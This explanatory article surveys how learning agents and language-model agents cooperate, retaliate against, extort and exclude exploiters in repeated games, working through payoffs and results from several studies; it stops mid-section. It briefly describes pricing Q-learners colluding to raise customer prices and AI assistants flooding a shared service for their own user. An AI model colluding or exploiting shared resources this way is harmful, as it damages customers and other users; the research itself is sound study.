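# How trained AI agents cooperate, retaliate and exclude exploiters in repeated interactions

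## Repeated games, exploiters and learning agents

In a repeated game, the same agents face the same choice repeatedly, and each can act on what the others did earlier. Economists, biologists and computer scientists study such games to find out when cooperation survives among agents that each pursue their own gain. These agents may be people, firms or animals. Increasingly, they are computer programs that learn by trial and error or run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

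An exploiter, or defector, is an agent that benefits from others' cooperation without cooperating in return. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of many AI assistants that share an online service with limited capacity. An assistant that floods the service with requests gets more done for its own user, but if enough assistants do this, the service slows down for everyone. The requests come too fast for users to approve one by one, so the outcome depends on each assistant's policy, the rule by which it chooses an action based on what it has observed.

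### One round and many rounds

The standard model of this conflict is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised 2025) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who in 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The payoffs below come from the experiments with learning agents in *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026). Each cell gives the payoff to the player whose choice is shown on the left.

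| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

If the partner cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better either way, so two self-interested players get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

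Playing more rounds does not by itself give players a reason to cooperate. Suppose both players know that there will be exactly ten rounds. They defect in the tenth, as they would in a single game, because no round follows it. They also defect in the ninth, because they know that both will defect in the tenth whatever they do now. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, and game theorists call it backward induction. Real people mostly ignore it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they play long games of known length much like games of unknown length, except in the last few rounds.

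The argument fails if the players don't know which round is the last. Suppose another round follows each round with probability δ, and the partner plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last action. An agent that always cooperates with this partner expects a total of 3/(1−δ). An agent that always defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1−δ). The two totals are equal at δ = 1/2, and above that cooperation earns more. An agent could also alternate between defecting and cooperating, which yields 5, 0, 5, 0, ... and beats steady cooperation until δ reaches 2/3. From there on, no deviation earns more than steady cooperation. A δ of 2/3 means a game of three rounds on average, so cooperation can be the best strategy even when games are short.

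Two tit-for-tat players are then in equilibrium, but so are two players who defect forever, since neither gains by being the only one to cooperate. The folk theorem shows that many other equilibria lie between these extremes. In one version, for any share of rounds from none to all, some equilibrium has the players cooperating with each other in that share. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) conclude in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* that knowing the equilibria is not enough to predict which one a population of learning agents will reach. That depends on how the agents learn and on the policies they start with.

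### Tit-for-tat and its relatives

Many of the best-known policies can be described by two probabilities, where p is the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated and q is the probability of cooperating after the partner defected. Tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q = 0, always-defect has 0 for both, and always-cooperate has 1 for both. Wolfe and Plotkin call the difference p − q the degree of reciprocity. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for the other two policies, which act the same way whatever the partner does and so give it no reason to cooperate.

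Tit-for-tat became famous by winning both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. But a policy's score depends on the other policies it plays against, and in a later tournament with nearly the same rules, tit-for-tat came fourteenth out of fifty.

Tit-for-tat also copes badly with mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other copies the defection in the next round, the first then copies that, and they keep taking turns defecting. With a small, constant error rate, their long-run average payoff falls to 2.25, the same as if both flipped coins. Generous tit-for-tat fixes this by forgiving some defections, keeping p at 1 but raising q above 0.

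The probability of forgiving a defection, q, can be as high as one third without making it advantageous to defect once against a cooperating partner. The defector gains 2 points (5 instead of 3). If it then returns to cooperation, the partner retaliates in the next round with probability 1 − q, and the defector gets 0 instead of 3. Its expected loss is therefore 3(1 − q), which is at least 2 as long as q is no more than one third. The general formula in the encyclopedia's entry also gives one third, although the entry's text gives the figure as 25 percent. Forgiveness lets a true exploiter earn more. Over ten rounds, always-defect earns 14 points against tit-for-tat and 26 on average against a generous version that forgives one defection in three.

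### Groups

In a public goods game, each of n > 2 players either contributes one unit or keeps it. The game multiplies the contributions by a factor k and splits the total equally among all players, including defectors, who kept their unit. If n_c players contribute, each contributor's payoff is n_c·k/n and each defector's is n_c·k/n + 1. Willis and colleagues set k to 2.

Suppose four players each have one unit to keep or contribute, and contributions are multiplied by k = 2 and split equally among all n players. If everyone contributes, each player gets 2, and if nobody does, each gets 1. If three contribute, they get 1.5 each and the defector gets 2.5. A contributor gets back only k/n of the unit they give up, which is half a unit here and less than a hundredth in a group of 256 with the same k. Whenever k lies between 1 and n, each player does best by defecting, but the group does best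 if everyone contributes.

Conditional cooperation means cooperating only as long as the partner, or enough of the group, has cooperated. It targets defectors less precisely in a group than in a pair. The players in this experiment are anonymous, and each sees only how many others cooperated in the last round. If one of the three contributors responds to the defector by withholding its own unit, the defector's payoff drops from 2.5 to 2, and the payoff of each remaining contributor drops from 1.5 to 1. The remaining contributors each lose as much as the defector, and if they respond by withholding too, the whole group moves towards defection.

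### How an agent comes by its policy

A reinforcement learning agent acts, receives payoffs and changes its policy to receive more, without anyone programming in a strategy such as tit-for-tat. Research on repeated games often uses two families of methods.

A Q-learning agent keeps a table with one row for each situation, such as "the partner cooperated last round". Each row holds a Q-value for each action, which is an estimate of the total payoff that will follow if the agent takes that action there. In the version that Russell and colleagues use, the agent plays a whole series of rounds, adds up what it earned from each point onwards, and moves each estimate a little towards that sum. The rule is Q ← Q + α(G − Q), where G is the sum and α, the learning rate, is 0.05. If an estimate was 10 and the agent went on to earn 14, the new estimate is 10.2. The agent usually picks the action with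 the higher Q-value but sometimes tries the other. At their setting, an action whose Q-value is one point higher is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked as the other. Without some exploration, an agent that began by defecting might never find out that its partner would have returned cooperation.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of keeping a table of values. The policy is set by adjustable numbers, which may be just p and q or the millions of weights in a neural network. The agent calculates, or estimates from sample games, which small change to these numbers would raise its payoff fastest, and makes that change. Wolfe and Plotkin show the effect in a simplified Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b. One more unit of cooperation lowers the agent's payoff by c, but a partner with degree of reciprocity r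 responds with r more units of its own, which are worth b·r to the agent. The agent therefore moves towards cooperation if r is greater than c/b, and towards defection if r is smaller. If c is half of b, the agent learns to cooperate with a tit-for-tat partner and to defect against an always-defect partner. It also learns to defect against an always-cooperate partner, so unconditional cooperation teaches the agent to exploit it.

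In their basic forms, both methods treat the partner as a fixed part of the environment. The agent learns what earns reward against the partner's current policy, even though the partner is changing that policy at the same time, partly in response to the agent.

An agent also learns the habits of the particular partners it trains with. Self-play means playing with those partners, and cross-play means playing with agents from another training run. Suppose two agents have learned together to defect in the first round, cooperate in the second whatever happened, and copy each other from then on. When they play each other, each loses two points in the first round, and they cooperate in every round after that. If one of them plays an ordinary tit-for-tat agent instead, the two take turns defecting for the rest of the game, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Both policies cooperate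 in self-play, so a good self-play score is weak evidence of how an agent will treat unfamiliar partners.

A language model's behaviour comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and from later tuning to follow instructions and solve problems. Most language models have had no training in the game at hand. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress that researchers have to build a reinforcement learner for one particular game, while a language model can play any game described to it in words. The model can adapt within a conversation because the prompt contains the actions of earlier rounds, but its weights do not change, and the next conversation starts afresh.

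Pretraining does not make such models naive cooperators. Tewolde and colleagues told six models to maximise their own points in single-round dilemmas, and five of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, defected nearly every time. The sixth, the older GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Repetition gives the models a reason to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium if further rounds are likely enough, although defection by everyone remains an equilibrium too.

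The two kinds of agent overlap. Willis and colleagues ask a language model once for a strategy in words, have the same model turn it into program code, and let the code play all twenty rounds. The code can react to what other players do, but the model cannot revise the strategy during the game. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) presents a reinforcement learner that works rather like a language model. Its core is a network pretrained on 200,000 recorded games between agents with random policies, which predicts how a game will continue. To choose an action, the agent uses this network to simulate the next 15 rounds and then favours the action that led to higher payoffs.

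### Retaliation, punishment and exclusion

An agent can respond to an exploiter with retaliation, costly punishment or exclusion, all of which are called "punishment" in everyday language. Retaliation means answering a defection by defecting against the same partner in later rounds, using only the ordinary moves of the game. Costly punishment is a separate action in which the agent gives up some of its own payoff to reduce the defector's. Exclusion means refusing further interaction with the defector or shutting it out of a shared resource.

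In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, two tit-for-tat agents earn 30 points each. If one agent is instead an exploiter that always defects, and its partner cooperates in the first round, the exploiter earns 5 points in that round and the partner earns 0. Their payoffs in the remaining nine rounds depend on how the partner responds.

| Response to the exploiter | Exploiter's total | First partner's total |
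|---|---|---|
| Go on cooperating | 50 | 0 |
| Retaliate (tit-for-tat) | 14 | 9 |
| Go on cooperating, but pay 0.5 after each defection to remove 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Leave for a cooperator, while the exploiter finds a new trusting partner every round | 50 | 27 |
| Leave for a cooperator, while everyone else refuses the exploiter | 5 | 27 |

Retaliation limits the exploiter's gain to the first round. From the second round on, each side gets 1 point per round, so the exploiter ends with less than half of what steady cooperation would have earned it. An agent that learns from its payoffs therefore has a strong reason to stop exploiting its partner. The exploiter in the example cannot learn, so the partner retaliates for nine rounds, getting 1 point in each, without changing the exploiter's behavior.

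The punishment rate in the table, one unit spent to remove ten, comes from the experiment on people in *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, where a participant could pay 1 to 5 cents after each round to take 10 to 50 cents from the partner. At that rate defection earns nothing, even against a partner the exploiter will never see again, which retaliation cannot achieve. But punishers have to pay for this deterrence, and *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2013) explains that cooperators who never punish benefit from it for free. These second-order free riders do better than the punishers and can displace them. Punishment can also drive away good partners. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* points out that a good cooperator sometimes fails by accident and, where partners are easy to change, may leave a partner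 who punishes the mistake for a more lenient one.

Contributors can gain by excluding a defector from a shared resource. In the four-player public goods game with three contributors and one defector, each contributor earns 1.5 and the defector earns 2.5. If the contributors keep the multiplied pot of 6 to themselves, they get 2 each and the defector is left with the 1 it kept. Sasaki and Uchida find in their model that exclusion can overcome the second-order free-rider problem even when excluders must give up some payoff to exclude and sometimes fail. Exclusion requires cooperators to be able to tell who contributed and to keep defectors out, which the anonymous players in Willis and colleagues' study could not do.

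In a pair, excluding an exploiter usually just means leaving. Over ten rounds, a player who leaves after the first scores 27 (0 in the first round and 3 in each of the other nine), while one who stays to retaliate scores 9. But leaving frees the exploiter to find new partners, and if each one starts by trusting it, it collects 5 every round and finishes with 50. The player who stays scores 18 points less than one who leaves, but keeps the exploiter from taking advantage of new partners.

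Whether leaving an exploiter protects other agents depends on what the exploiter's next partner knows about its past. In the populations that Russell and colleagues study, the next partner knows nothing because agents have no record of how a new partner behaved earlier. Each new pair must also play at least one round before either agent can leave, so an exploiter can defect, switch partners and never face retaliation. Agents in these populations may still learn Out-for-Tat, the rule of leaving a partner who defected and staying with one who cooperated, but they can apply it only after the exploiter has earned its first 5 points from them.

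## The view that selfish learning ends in defection

Retaliation and exclusion restrain exploiters only if agents learn to use them. A long line of research suggests that agents who each maximise their own reward will not learn to do so and will end up in mutual defection, even in long games where reciprocity would earn both more reward.

According to this argument, agents learn to defect before they can learn to reciprocate. Tit-for-tat gives a partner a reason to cooperate, but at the start of training both agents choose more or less at random. Against a partner whose choices don't depend on one's own, defecting earns more in every round, so each agent learns to defect more often. Once both defect nearly all the time, an agent that tries cooperating on its own earns less. Cooperation is still an equilibrium of the game, but the agents have moved away from it through changes that each improved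 an agent's own reward when it was made.

### Pairs of selfish learners

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, tested this view on pairs of policy-gradient agents in conditions that favoured cooperation. Each agent remembered what both players had done in the previous round, which is enough memory for tit-for-tat and several other policies that sustain cooperation. Games lasted 20 rounds on average, and the agents began each one as if both had just cooperated. People often learn to cooperate in games like these. The agents did so reliably only when the researchers made defecting so much less tempting that cooperating was the better choice even in a single round, which meant the game was no longer a dilemma.

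Lerer and Peysakhovich explain the result by the size of each outcome's basin of attraction, the set of starting policies from which learning leads to that outcome. Mutual defection is simple, and many starting policies lead to it. Cooperation lasts only if both agents respond to each other in the right way at the same time, and few random starting policies come close to that.

Evolutionary models had given more reason to expect cooperation. If a few tit-for-tat players appear in a large population of defectors, each loses one round to every defector it meets but cooperates for a whole game whenever it meets another tit-for-tat player. In long games the gain outweighs the losses, and tit-for-tat spreads. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that this can't happen in a fixed pair, because a learner that discovers tit-for-tat by chance has only one partner to play.

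They found the same pattern in a more complex game called Coins, in which two agents move around a five-by-five board collecting coins of two colours. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Agents trained on their own reward learned to take coins of either colour and averaged 2 points a game. Agents trained on the sum of both rewards left each other's coins alone and averaged 68.

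In later simulations, pairs of selfish learners rarely ended up cooperating. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021), McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues started 100,000 pairs from random policies. Cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 1 and raised the partner's by 2. Each learner tried small random changes to its policy and kept those that raised its own payoff. About 6 percent of pairs ended in mutual cooperation, and the overwhelming majority in mutual defection. Wolfe and Plotkin ran 1,000 isolated pairs of gradient learners with a simpler kind of policy, and only 1.1 percent kept cooperating.

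### Why the partner's reciprocity matters

Wolfe and Plotkin's condition is that cooperating more raises an agent's payoff only if its partner's degree of reciprocity exceeds c/b. This follows from a short calculation. A policy again consists of p and q, and they call q, the probability of cooperating after a defection, forgiveness. If in the long run the agent cooperates in a share x of rounds and its partner in a share y, the agent's average payoff is b·y − c·x.

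The partner's behaviour depends on the agent's. If the partner forgives with probability f and has degree of reciprocity r, it cooperates in a share y = f + r·x of rounds. Putting this into the payoff gives

payoff = b·f + (b·r − c)·x

The agent can change only x, not b·f. Raising x increases its payoff only if b·r − c is positive, which is the condition r > c/b.

Raising either p or q makes the agent cooperate more, so both parts of its gradient contain the factor b·r − c. If s is the agent's own degree of reciprocity, they are

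gradient in p = (b·r − c) · y / (1 − r·s)

gradient in q = (b·r − c) · (1 − y) / (1 − r·s)

The first line contains y because an agent uses p only after its partner has cooperated, and the second contains 1 − y because the agent uses q only after its partner has defected. Against a partner that nearly always defects, q therefore falls quickly while p hardly changes.

The condition explains why so few pairs end up cooperating. With b = 1 and c = 1/2, a partner's degree of reciprocity, p − q, has to exceed 1/2. If p and q are random numbers between 0 and 1, the chance of this is one in eight. Both members of a pair therefore start above the threshold in one pair out of 64, or 1.6 percent. Policies shift during learning, so the share of pairs that end up cooperating could differ, but in the simulation it was close, at 1.1 percent.

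### Equal and unequal learning rates

A population of learners can escape defection even when pairs get stuck in it. Wolfe and Plotkin gave 2,500 agents random values of p and q, again with b = 1 and c = 1/2. At each step, every agent plays the whole population, then all agents simultaneously take one gradient step to raise their own average payoffs. The size of an agent's step depends on its learning rate. Occasional errors keep p and q between 0.001 and 0.999. In one population, every agent had a learning rate of 0.2. In the other, the rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39, with the same average.

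The population with equal rates ended in always-defect, with payoffs of almost zero. The population with unequal rates approached generous tit-for-tat, which pays each agent 0.499 a round. Each agent would get 0.4995 if everyone cooperated unconditionally, so guarding against exploiters reduced their payoffs very little.

In both populations, few agents at first reciprocated strongly enough to make cooperating with them the better choice, so all agents lowered both p and q. Fast learners soon stopped forgiving defection altogether, and their p fell a lot too. Slow learners had changed little by then, so they did most of their learning among defectors, who cooperate so rarely that p almost never applies. In a population made up entirely of defectors, q falls 999 times as fast as p. Slow learners that started with a high p therefore also stopped forgiving defection, but would still return cooperation.

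At this point no agent forgave, and the agents differed only in p. The population with unequal rates had more outright defectors and a lower mean p, but its most reciprocal agents had a higher p than any agent in the other population. Two such agents sustain long runs of cooperation with each other, so they gain more than others do from raising p further. They moved towards tit-for-tat, and as their number grew, the defectors also began to gain from cooperating. In the population with equal rates, no agent's p had stayed high enough to start this process.

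Learning rates mattered only in the early phase. When Wolfe and Plotkin switched the population with unequal rates to a low, equal rate after forgiveness had collapsed, it still went on to cooperate. Giving the other population unequal rates at that point was too late to make it cooperate.

By step 5,800, every agent in the cooperating population had raised p to its maximum, and q averaged 0.41. The average then rose slowly towards 0.499, the value at which an agent's degree of reciprocity, r, equals c/b. At that value, b·r − c is zero, so a partner earns the same whatever it does and has no reason to change. If agents forgive more than this, a partner earns more by exploiting them. A few agents started to exploit the others as average forgiveness neared that level, and the rest responded by forgiving less. The population was still settling after 25,000 steps.

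### What the proofs cover

Wolfe and Plotkin also prove that once all agents have stopped forgiving, every agent reaches tit-for-tat in a finite number of steps if q stays at its minimum and the agents' initial scores add up to more than zero. An agent's score is (b·r − c)(r + 1), which is positive if its degree of reciprocity, r, exceeds c/b. A tit-for-tat agent scores about 1 and an always-defect agent −1/2, so in a population containing only these two types, slightly more than a third must play tit-for-tat for the total to be positive.

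The condition that guarantees always-defect is much stricter, because the proof must rule out a recovery led by the most reciprocal agents. The total must stay negative even after each positive score is multiplied by the largest weight it could have in any agent's gradient. For a tit-for-tat agent that weight is more than 60,000, so one such agent among 2,500 is enough to violate the condition. Many populations meet neither condition, and the theorem does not determine their outcome.

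Both simulated populations were in this undecided region just after forgiveness collapsed. The population with equal rates met the condition for always-defect by step 1,900, so it is certain to end there. No such proof exists for the cooperating population, because the tit-for-tat half of the theorem applies only while nobody forgives, and this population began to forgive again before it met the condition. In the full model this restriction must eventually fail, since agents become more forgiving once everyone's degree of reciprocity exceeds c/b. The evidence that the population ends at generous tit-for-tat therefore comes from simulation.

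Unequal learning rates also help a population recover from disturbances. Suppose all agents play generous tit-for-tat and each becomes more forgiving by one part in a million. Their degree of reciprocity drops just below c/b, and defecting now pays slightly. If the agents all learn at the same rate, they stay identical, and each keeps facing partners below the threshold. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that such a population never returns to generous tit-for-tat, provided the learning rate is not too large (up to 0.25 with these payoffs). If the rates are unequal, the agents become different at the first step, the slow learners keep a high p, and cooperation returns. In 500 simulations for each kind of population, with random disturbances to some or all of 250 agents, all agents in the populations with unequal rates regained maximum p, while none did in the populations with equal rates.

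The outcome is more predictable in larger populations. Some groups of 10 agents cooperated and others defected under the same settings. With 1,000 agents, the ratio of benefit to cost and the spread of learning rates almost completely determined the result. A wider spread allowed cooperation at lower ratios, but no spread was enough at the lowest ratios.

Adding a little random noise to each policy update can also preserve variety, and it led a population with equal learning rates close to generous tit-for-tat. Nearly all the isolated pairs failed even though their updates were noisy too, so the benefit comes from variety across many partners.

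### Changing partners

Changing partners often can have the same effect. In *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021) simulated 1,000 gradient learners with equal learning rates and the payoffs used earlier, where mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1. Each agent adjusted its policy slightly after each long game with one partner. When agents kept the same partner, the average payoff ended only a little above 1. When they changed partners at random after every game, the average payoff fell at first, then rose to 3 as the whole population came to cooperate.

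The rise in cooperation again began with a few agents close to tit-for-tat. While most agents still had random policies, they were too rare to stop cooperation from declining. Once defection had spread, they gained by cooperating more with each other, and any defector that met one of them learned that cooperating brought higher rewards.

Equal learning rates are enough in McAvoy and colleagues' model but not in Wolfe and Plotkin's population, probably because the agents respond to partners differently. Wolfe and Plotkin's agents respond to the average of all partners, so agents with the same policy continue to share it. In McAvoy and colleagues' model, two agents with the same policy meet different partners and end up with different policies.

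McAvoy and colleagues note that if every agent starts out defecting unconditionally, changing partners cannot get them to reciprocate. Starting out cooperating does not guarantee lasting cooperation either. Two agents that cooperate unconditionally learn to defect against each other, whereas two tit-for-tat agents keep cooperating, even though both pairs behave identically in the first game.

### Q-learners and exploration

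Even a pair of agents can escape mutual defection under some learning methods. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* for an agent that plays against a copy of itself, with both using the same table of Q-values. They are interested in pricing software, where cooperation between sellers means higher prices for customers.

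The copies start out defecting, but their table gives too high a value to cooperating after a round of mutual defection. As they keep defecting, the Q-value of defecting falls towards what defection earns, until it drops below the untested value of cooperating. Both copies then switch to cooperation in the same round. At first they return to defection in the next round, because defecting still has the higher value after mutual cooperation. That value also falls as they alternate, and eventually they cooperate in every round. They have learned win-stay, lose-shift, which means cooperating after any round in which both players made the same choice and defecting otherwise.

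This counterexample is real but narrow. The proof relies on both agents using copies of one table. Without exploration, they always act alike, so neither is ever exploited by cooperating while the other defects. Bertrand and colleagues do, however, cite simulations in which separate learners also cooperate most of the time. The result also depends on the payoffs. Win-stay, lose-shift can last only if the discount factor, the weight an agent puts on the next round relative to this one, exceeds the gain from exploiting a cooperator divided by the loss from mutual defection, both measured against mutual cooperation. With payoffs of 5 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, that ratio is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1. A discount factor is always below 1, so win-stay, lose-shift cannot last with these payoffs. Finally, exploration has to be rare. When the agents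 in their experiments chose the lower-valued action 20 percent of the time, none learned to cooperate.

Exploration also undermined cooperation in a much larger system. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on a grid, where each played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. A single neural network estimated the Q-values for all of them, a common way to make training more efficient. Each agent saw only its own and its neighbours' last actions. The researchers varied how randomly the agents acted during training, then stopped the learning and measured how often the agents cooperated.

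Cooperation remained fairly common when agents explored little, even though each learned from its own reward. It declined smoothly as exploration increased or as the payoffs favoured defection more strongly. Training did not break down, but the network settled on nearly equal Q-values for cooperating and defecting, so the agents no longer had much reason to prefer either.

Weng and Lee attribute the decline to the shared network, which has to fit the experience of agents in different situations and at different stages of training. Their best evidence is that cooperation held steady under heavy exploration when they added the level of exploration and the stage of training to the network's inputs. Splitting the agents among ten separate networks provides weaker evidence. It made cooperation less sensitive to heavy exploration, but cooperation was so much lower to begin with that they had to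 set the threshold for collapse at 15 percent cooperation instead of 55.

Randomness thus helped Wolfe and Plotkin's population but harmed this one, probably because it entered through policy updates in the first and through individual actions in the second. Noisy updates make agents differ from one another, so some remain reciprocal when others do not. Exploration in a shared network leaves all 900 agents with the same policy and makes a neighbour's action a less reliable sign of how it will respond to cooperation.

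### One reciprocating partner

A selfish learner may reach cooperation with a different kind of partner even when two selfish learners would not. In their study of 100,000 pairs, McAvoy and colleagues also tested a learning rule that balances fairness and efficiency. When the two players' payoffs are close, an agent using this rule mostly keeps changes that raise their total. When the payoffs are far apart, it mostly keeps changes that narrow the gap. If both agents start by always defecting, their payoffs are equal but low, so the fair learner begins to cooperate occasionally. The fairness part of its rule stops it from cooperating unconditionally, and its selfish partner learns to cooperate because doing so raises its own payoff. Such pairs almost always reached mutual cooperation, while two selfish learners never left mutual defection.

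McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules compete, with the more profitable rule spreading through a population. When they compared payoffs after fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learning won. After about 60 steps, the fair rule took over even from a small initial share. A selfish learner never earned less than a fair partner in the same game, but selfish learners earned so little when paired with each other that their rule died out. Selfish learning could survive in games where selfish pairs already reach the highest total payoff, such as some in which the players do best by choosing opposite actions.

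People don't seem to learn in a purely selfish way either. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which students played 60 rounds against a program without knowing it was one. Students earned the most money by cooperating in every round, both against generous programs and against extortionate ones, which took the larger share of the gains. Cooperation rose from 31 to 85 percent against the strongly generous program but stayed at about a third against the strongly extortionate one. Many students evidently gave up money rather than accept an unfair split, so results about selfish learners may not carry over to people.

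Lerer and Peysakhovich ran the clearest test of whether selfishness itself causes defection, using the Coins game. They paired a new selfish learner with a teacher that had a fixed policy. The teacher left the learner's coins alone until the learner had gained too much at the teacher's expense, then defected long enough to wipe out the gain before cooperating again. The learner was rewarded only for its own points, just like the agents that had grabbed every coin when they trained together. It learned to cooperate with this teacher, but it learned to take every coin when paired with a teacher that cooperated unconditionally.

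The pessimistic view is therefore right about two selfish gradient learners that start from random policies and learn only from each other, since nearly all such pairs end in defection. But this result doesn't extend to all selfish learning, because a selfish agent learns to cooperate if enough of the partners it meets during training reciprocate more strongly than c/b. In these studies, that reciprocity came from slow learners, from chance differences between agents or from a teacher designed by the researchers.

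## The view that agents can learn to retaliate and then cooperate

Selfish agents learn to cooperate with partners that reciprocate. One explanation for why a selfish agent would itself learn to reciprocate is that returning cooperation and retaliating against defection change the partner's later behavior in ways that benefit the agent.

In its strongest form, the view is that selfish agents can learn to retaliate and then cooperate without built-in fairness or a teacher, as long as their training lets them see how partners respond to them. Some researchers do this by training agents to account for what a partner will learn. Others give agents such varied partners that each agent has to work out during the game who it is facing.

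### Anticipating the partner's next learning step

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first of these methods, known as LOLA. Suppose that one adjustable number, θ1, sets agent 1's policy, another, θ2, sets agent 2's, and the agents expect payoffs V1 and V2. An ordinary policy-gradient learner, which Foerster and colleagues call naive, changes θ1 to raise V1 as if θ2 would stay the same. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is about to take a naive learning step, and tries to raise the payoff it will get after that step. Its update is proportional to

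∂V1/∂θ1 + η · (∂V1/∂θ2) · (∂²V2/∂θ1∂θ2)

where η is the learning rate it assumes for the partner. The first term is the naive update. In the second term, ∂V1/∂θ2 measures how much agent 1 gains when the partner's policy changes, and the last factor measures how much agent 1 can redirect the partner's next step by changing θ1.

The second term gives the agent a reason to reciprocate. A naive partner learns to cooperate more only if the agent's degree of reciprocity exceeds c/b, so a more reciprocal agent gets a more cooperative partner after the next step. Unlike a naive learner, a LOLA agent takes that benefit into account.

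Foerster and colleagues tested pairs of agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma where steady cooperation gives each agent −1 a round and mutual defection gives each −2. Over 50 training runs, naive pairs averaged −1.98 and LOLA pairs averaged −1.06, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. An agent also gained by adopting LOLA whether or not its partner used it. Against a naive partner, a LOLA agent got −1.28 and a naive agent got −1.99. Against a LOLA partner, a LOLA agent got −1.04 and a naive agent got −1.54.

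LOLA agents need detailed information about their partners, including their partners' payoffs and exact policy parameters. In the coin-collecting game, about 80 percent of the coins taken by LOLA agents with this information were their own colour. When the agents had to estimate the partner's policy from its actions, the share fell to about 60 percent, not far above the 50 percent that indiscriminate collecting would give.

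A LOLA agent also assumes that its partner is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) call this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. They trained pairs of update rules in which each agent's assumption about the other is correct. These pairs earned nearly the highest possible total in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma but did not learn tit-for-tat. LOLA may therefore find tit-for-tat partly because of its mistaken assumption.

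### From extortion to cooperation

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) explain why anticipating a partner's learning can lead to cooperation, and when it fails to. They begin with extortion, a strategy that makes cooperation the partner's best reply while the extorter keeps the larger share. William Press and Freeman Dyson described such strategies in 2012.

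A simple extorter shows how this works. Suppose that a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 2, so each player gains 1 point from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection. The extorter never cooperates after its partner defects, and cooperates only three times out of four after its partner cooperates. A partner that always cooperates then averages 0.5 points a round, while the extorter averages 1.25. The partner gets less than it would under fair cooperation, but it would average 0 in the long run by always defecting, so if it learns from its own payoffs, it learns to cooperate despite the unfair split.

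Meulemans and colleagues trained learning-aware agents to influence partners in this way. Each agent plays a series of games against a naive learner that updates its policy between games. The agent remembers the whole series and learns from the total reward, including any later gains from changing the partner's policy. Unlike LOLA, the method does not need access to the partner's policy or learning rule.

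Using the payoffs from the example, the researchers first paired a learning-aware agent with naive learners. It learned to extort them, even if it started out always defecting. They then paired two agents that had learned extortion, and the two came to cooperate. With simple extorters, this happens because each returns cooperation often enough that the other gains by cooperating more. Each therefore has a reason to return cooperation more often, and if both do so until they return it every time, they are playing tit-for-tat and get 1 point each.

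Cooperation also emerged when learning-aware agents trained in a group that included naive learners, but groups made up only of learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. In those groups, no agent could watch a partner learn during a series of games, so none could learn from experience that retaliation could make a partner more cooperative. In the mixed group, the learning-aware agents had a reason to move from defection to extortion because they played naive learners, and then from extortion to cooperation because they also played each other.

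The same account explains a weakness of LOLA. If a LOLA agent looks only a few learning steps ahead, the partner it models still plays much like the real one, which may itself be an extorter. The agent therefore has to adapt to extortion as well as extort. If it looks many steps ahead, the modelled partner has already given in to extortion. Meulemans and colleagues found that both agents then try to extort each other and earn little. They also found that a new naive learner trained against one of these agents ended up cooperating on unfair terms.

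The researchers obtained similar results with neural networks, including in a two-player game in which apples grow only if somebody spends time cleaning a river. Each player can leave the cleaning to the other or "zap" the other, which freezes it for a while. After training in a mixed group, learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more evenly with each other and zapped each other less than agents trained by earlier methods. They still made naive partners do most of the cleaning, but naive partners earned more with them than with agents trained by the earlier methods.

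### Working out whom one is facing

Requiring two separate kinds of learner is awkward because developers would have to deliberately add naive learners to the training group. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues argue in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that one agent can fill both roles. It can adapt to its partner during a game, as a naive learner does between games, while training slowly changes its network over many games.

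Their agents play a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs that Meulemans and colleagues used. Each agent plays half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed policy. The fixed policy has five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent sees only the moves and payoffs so far, not which kind of partner it has.

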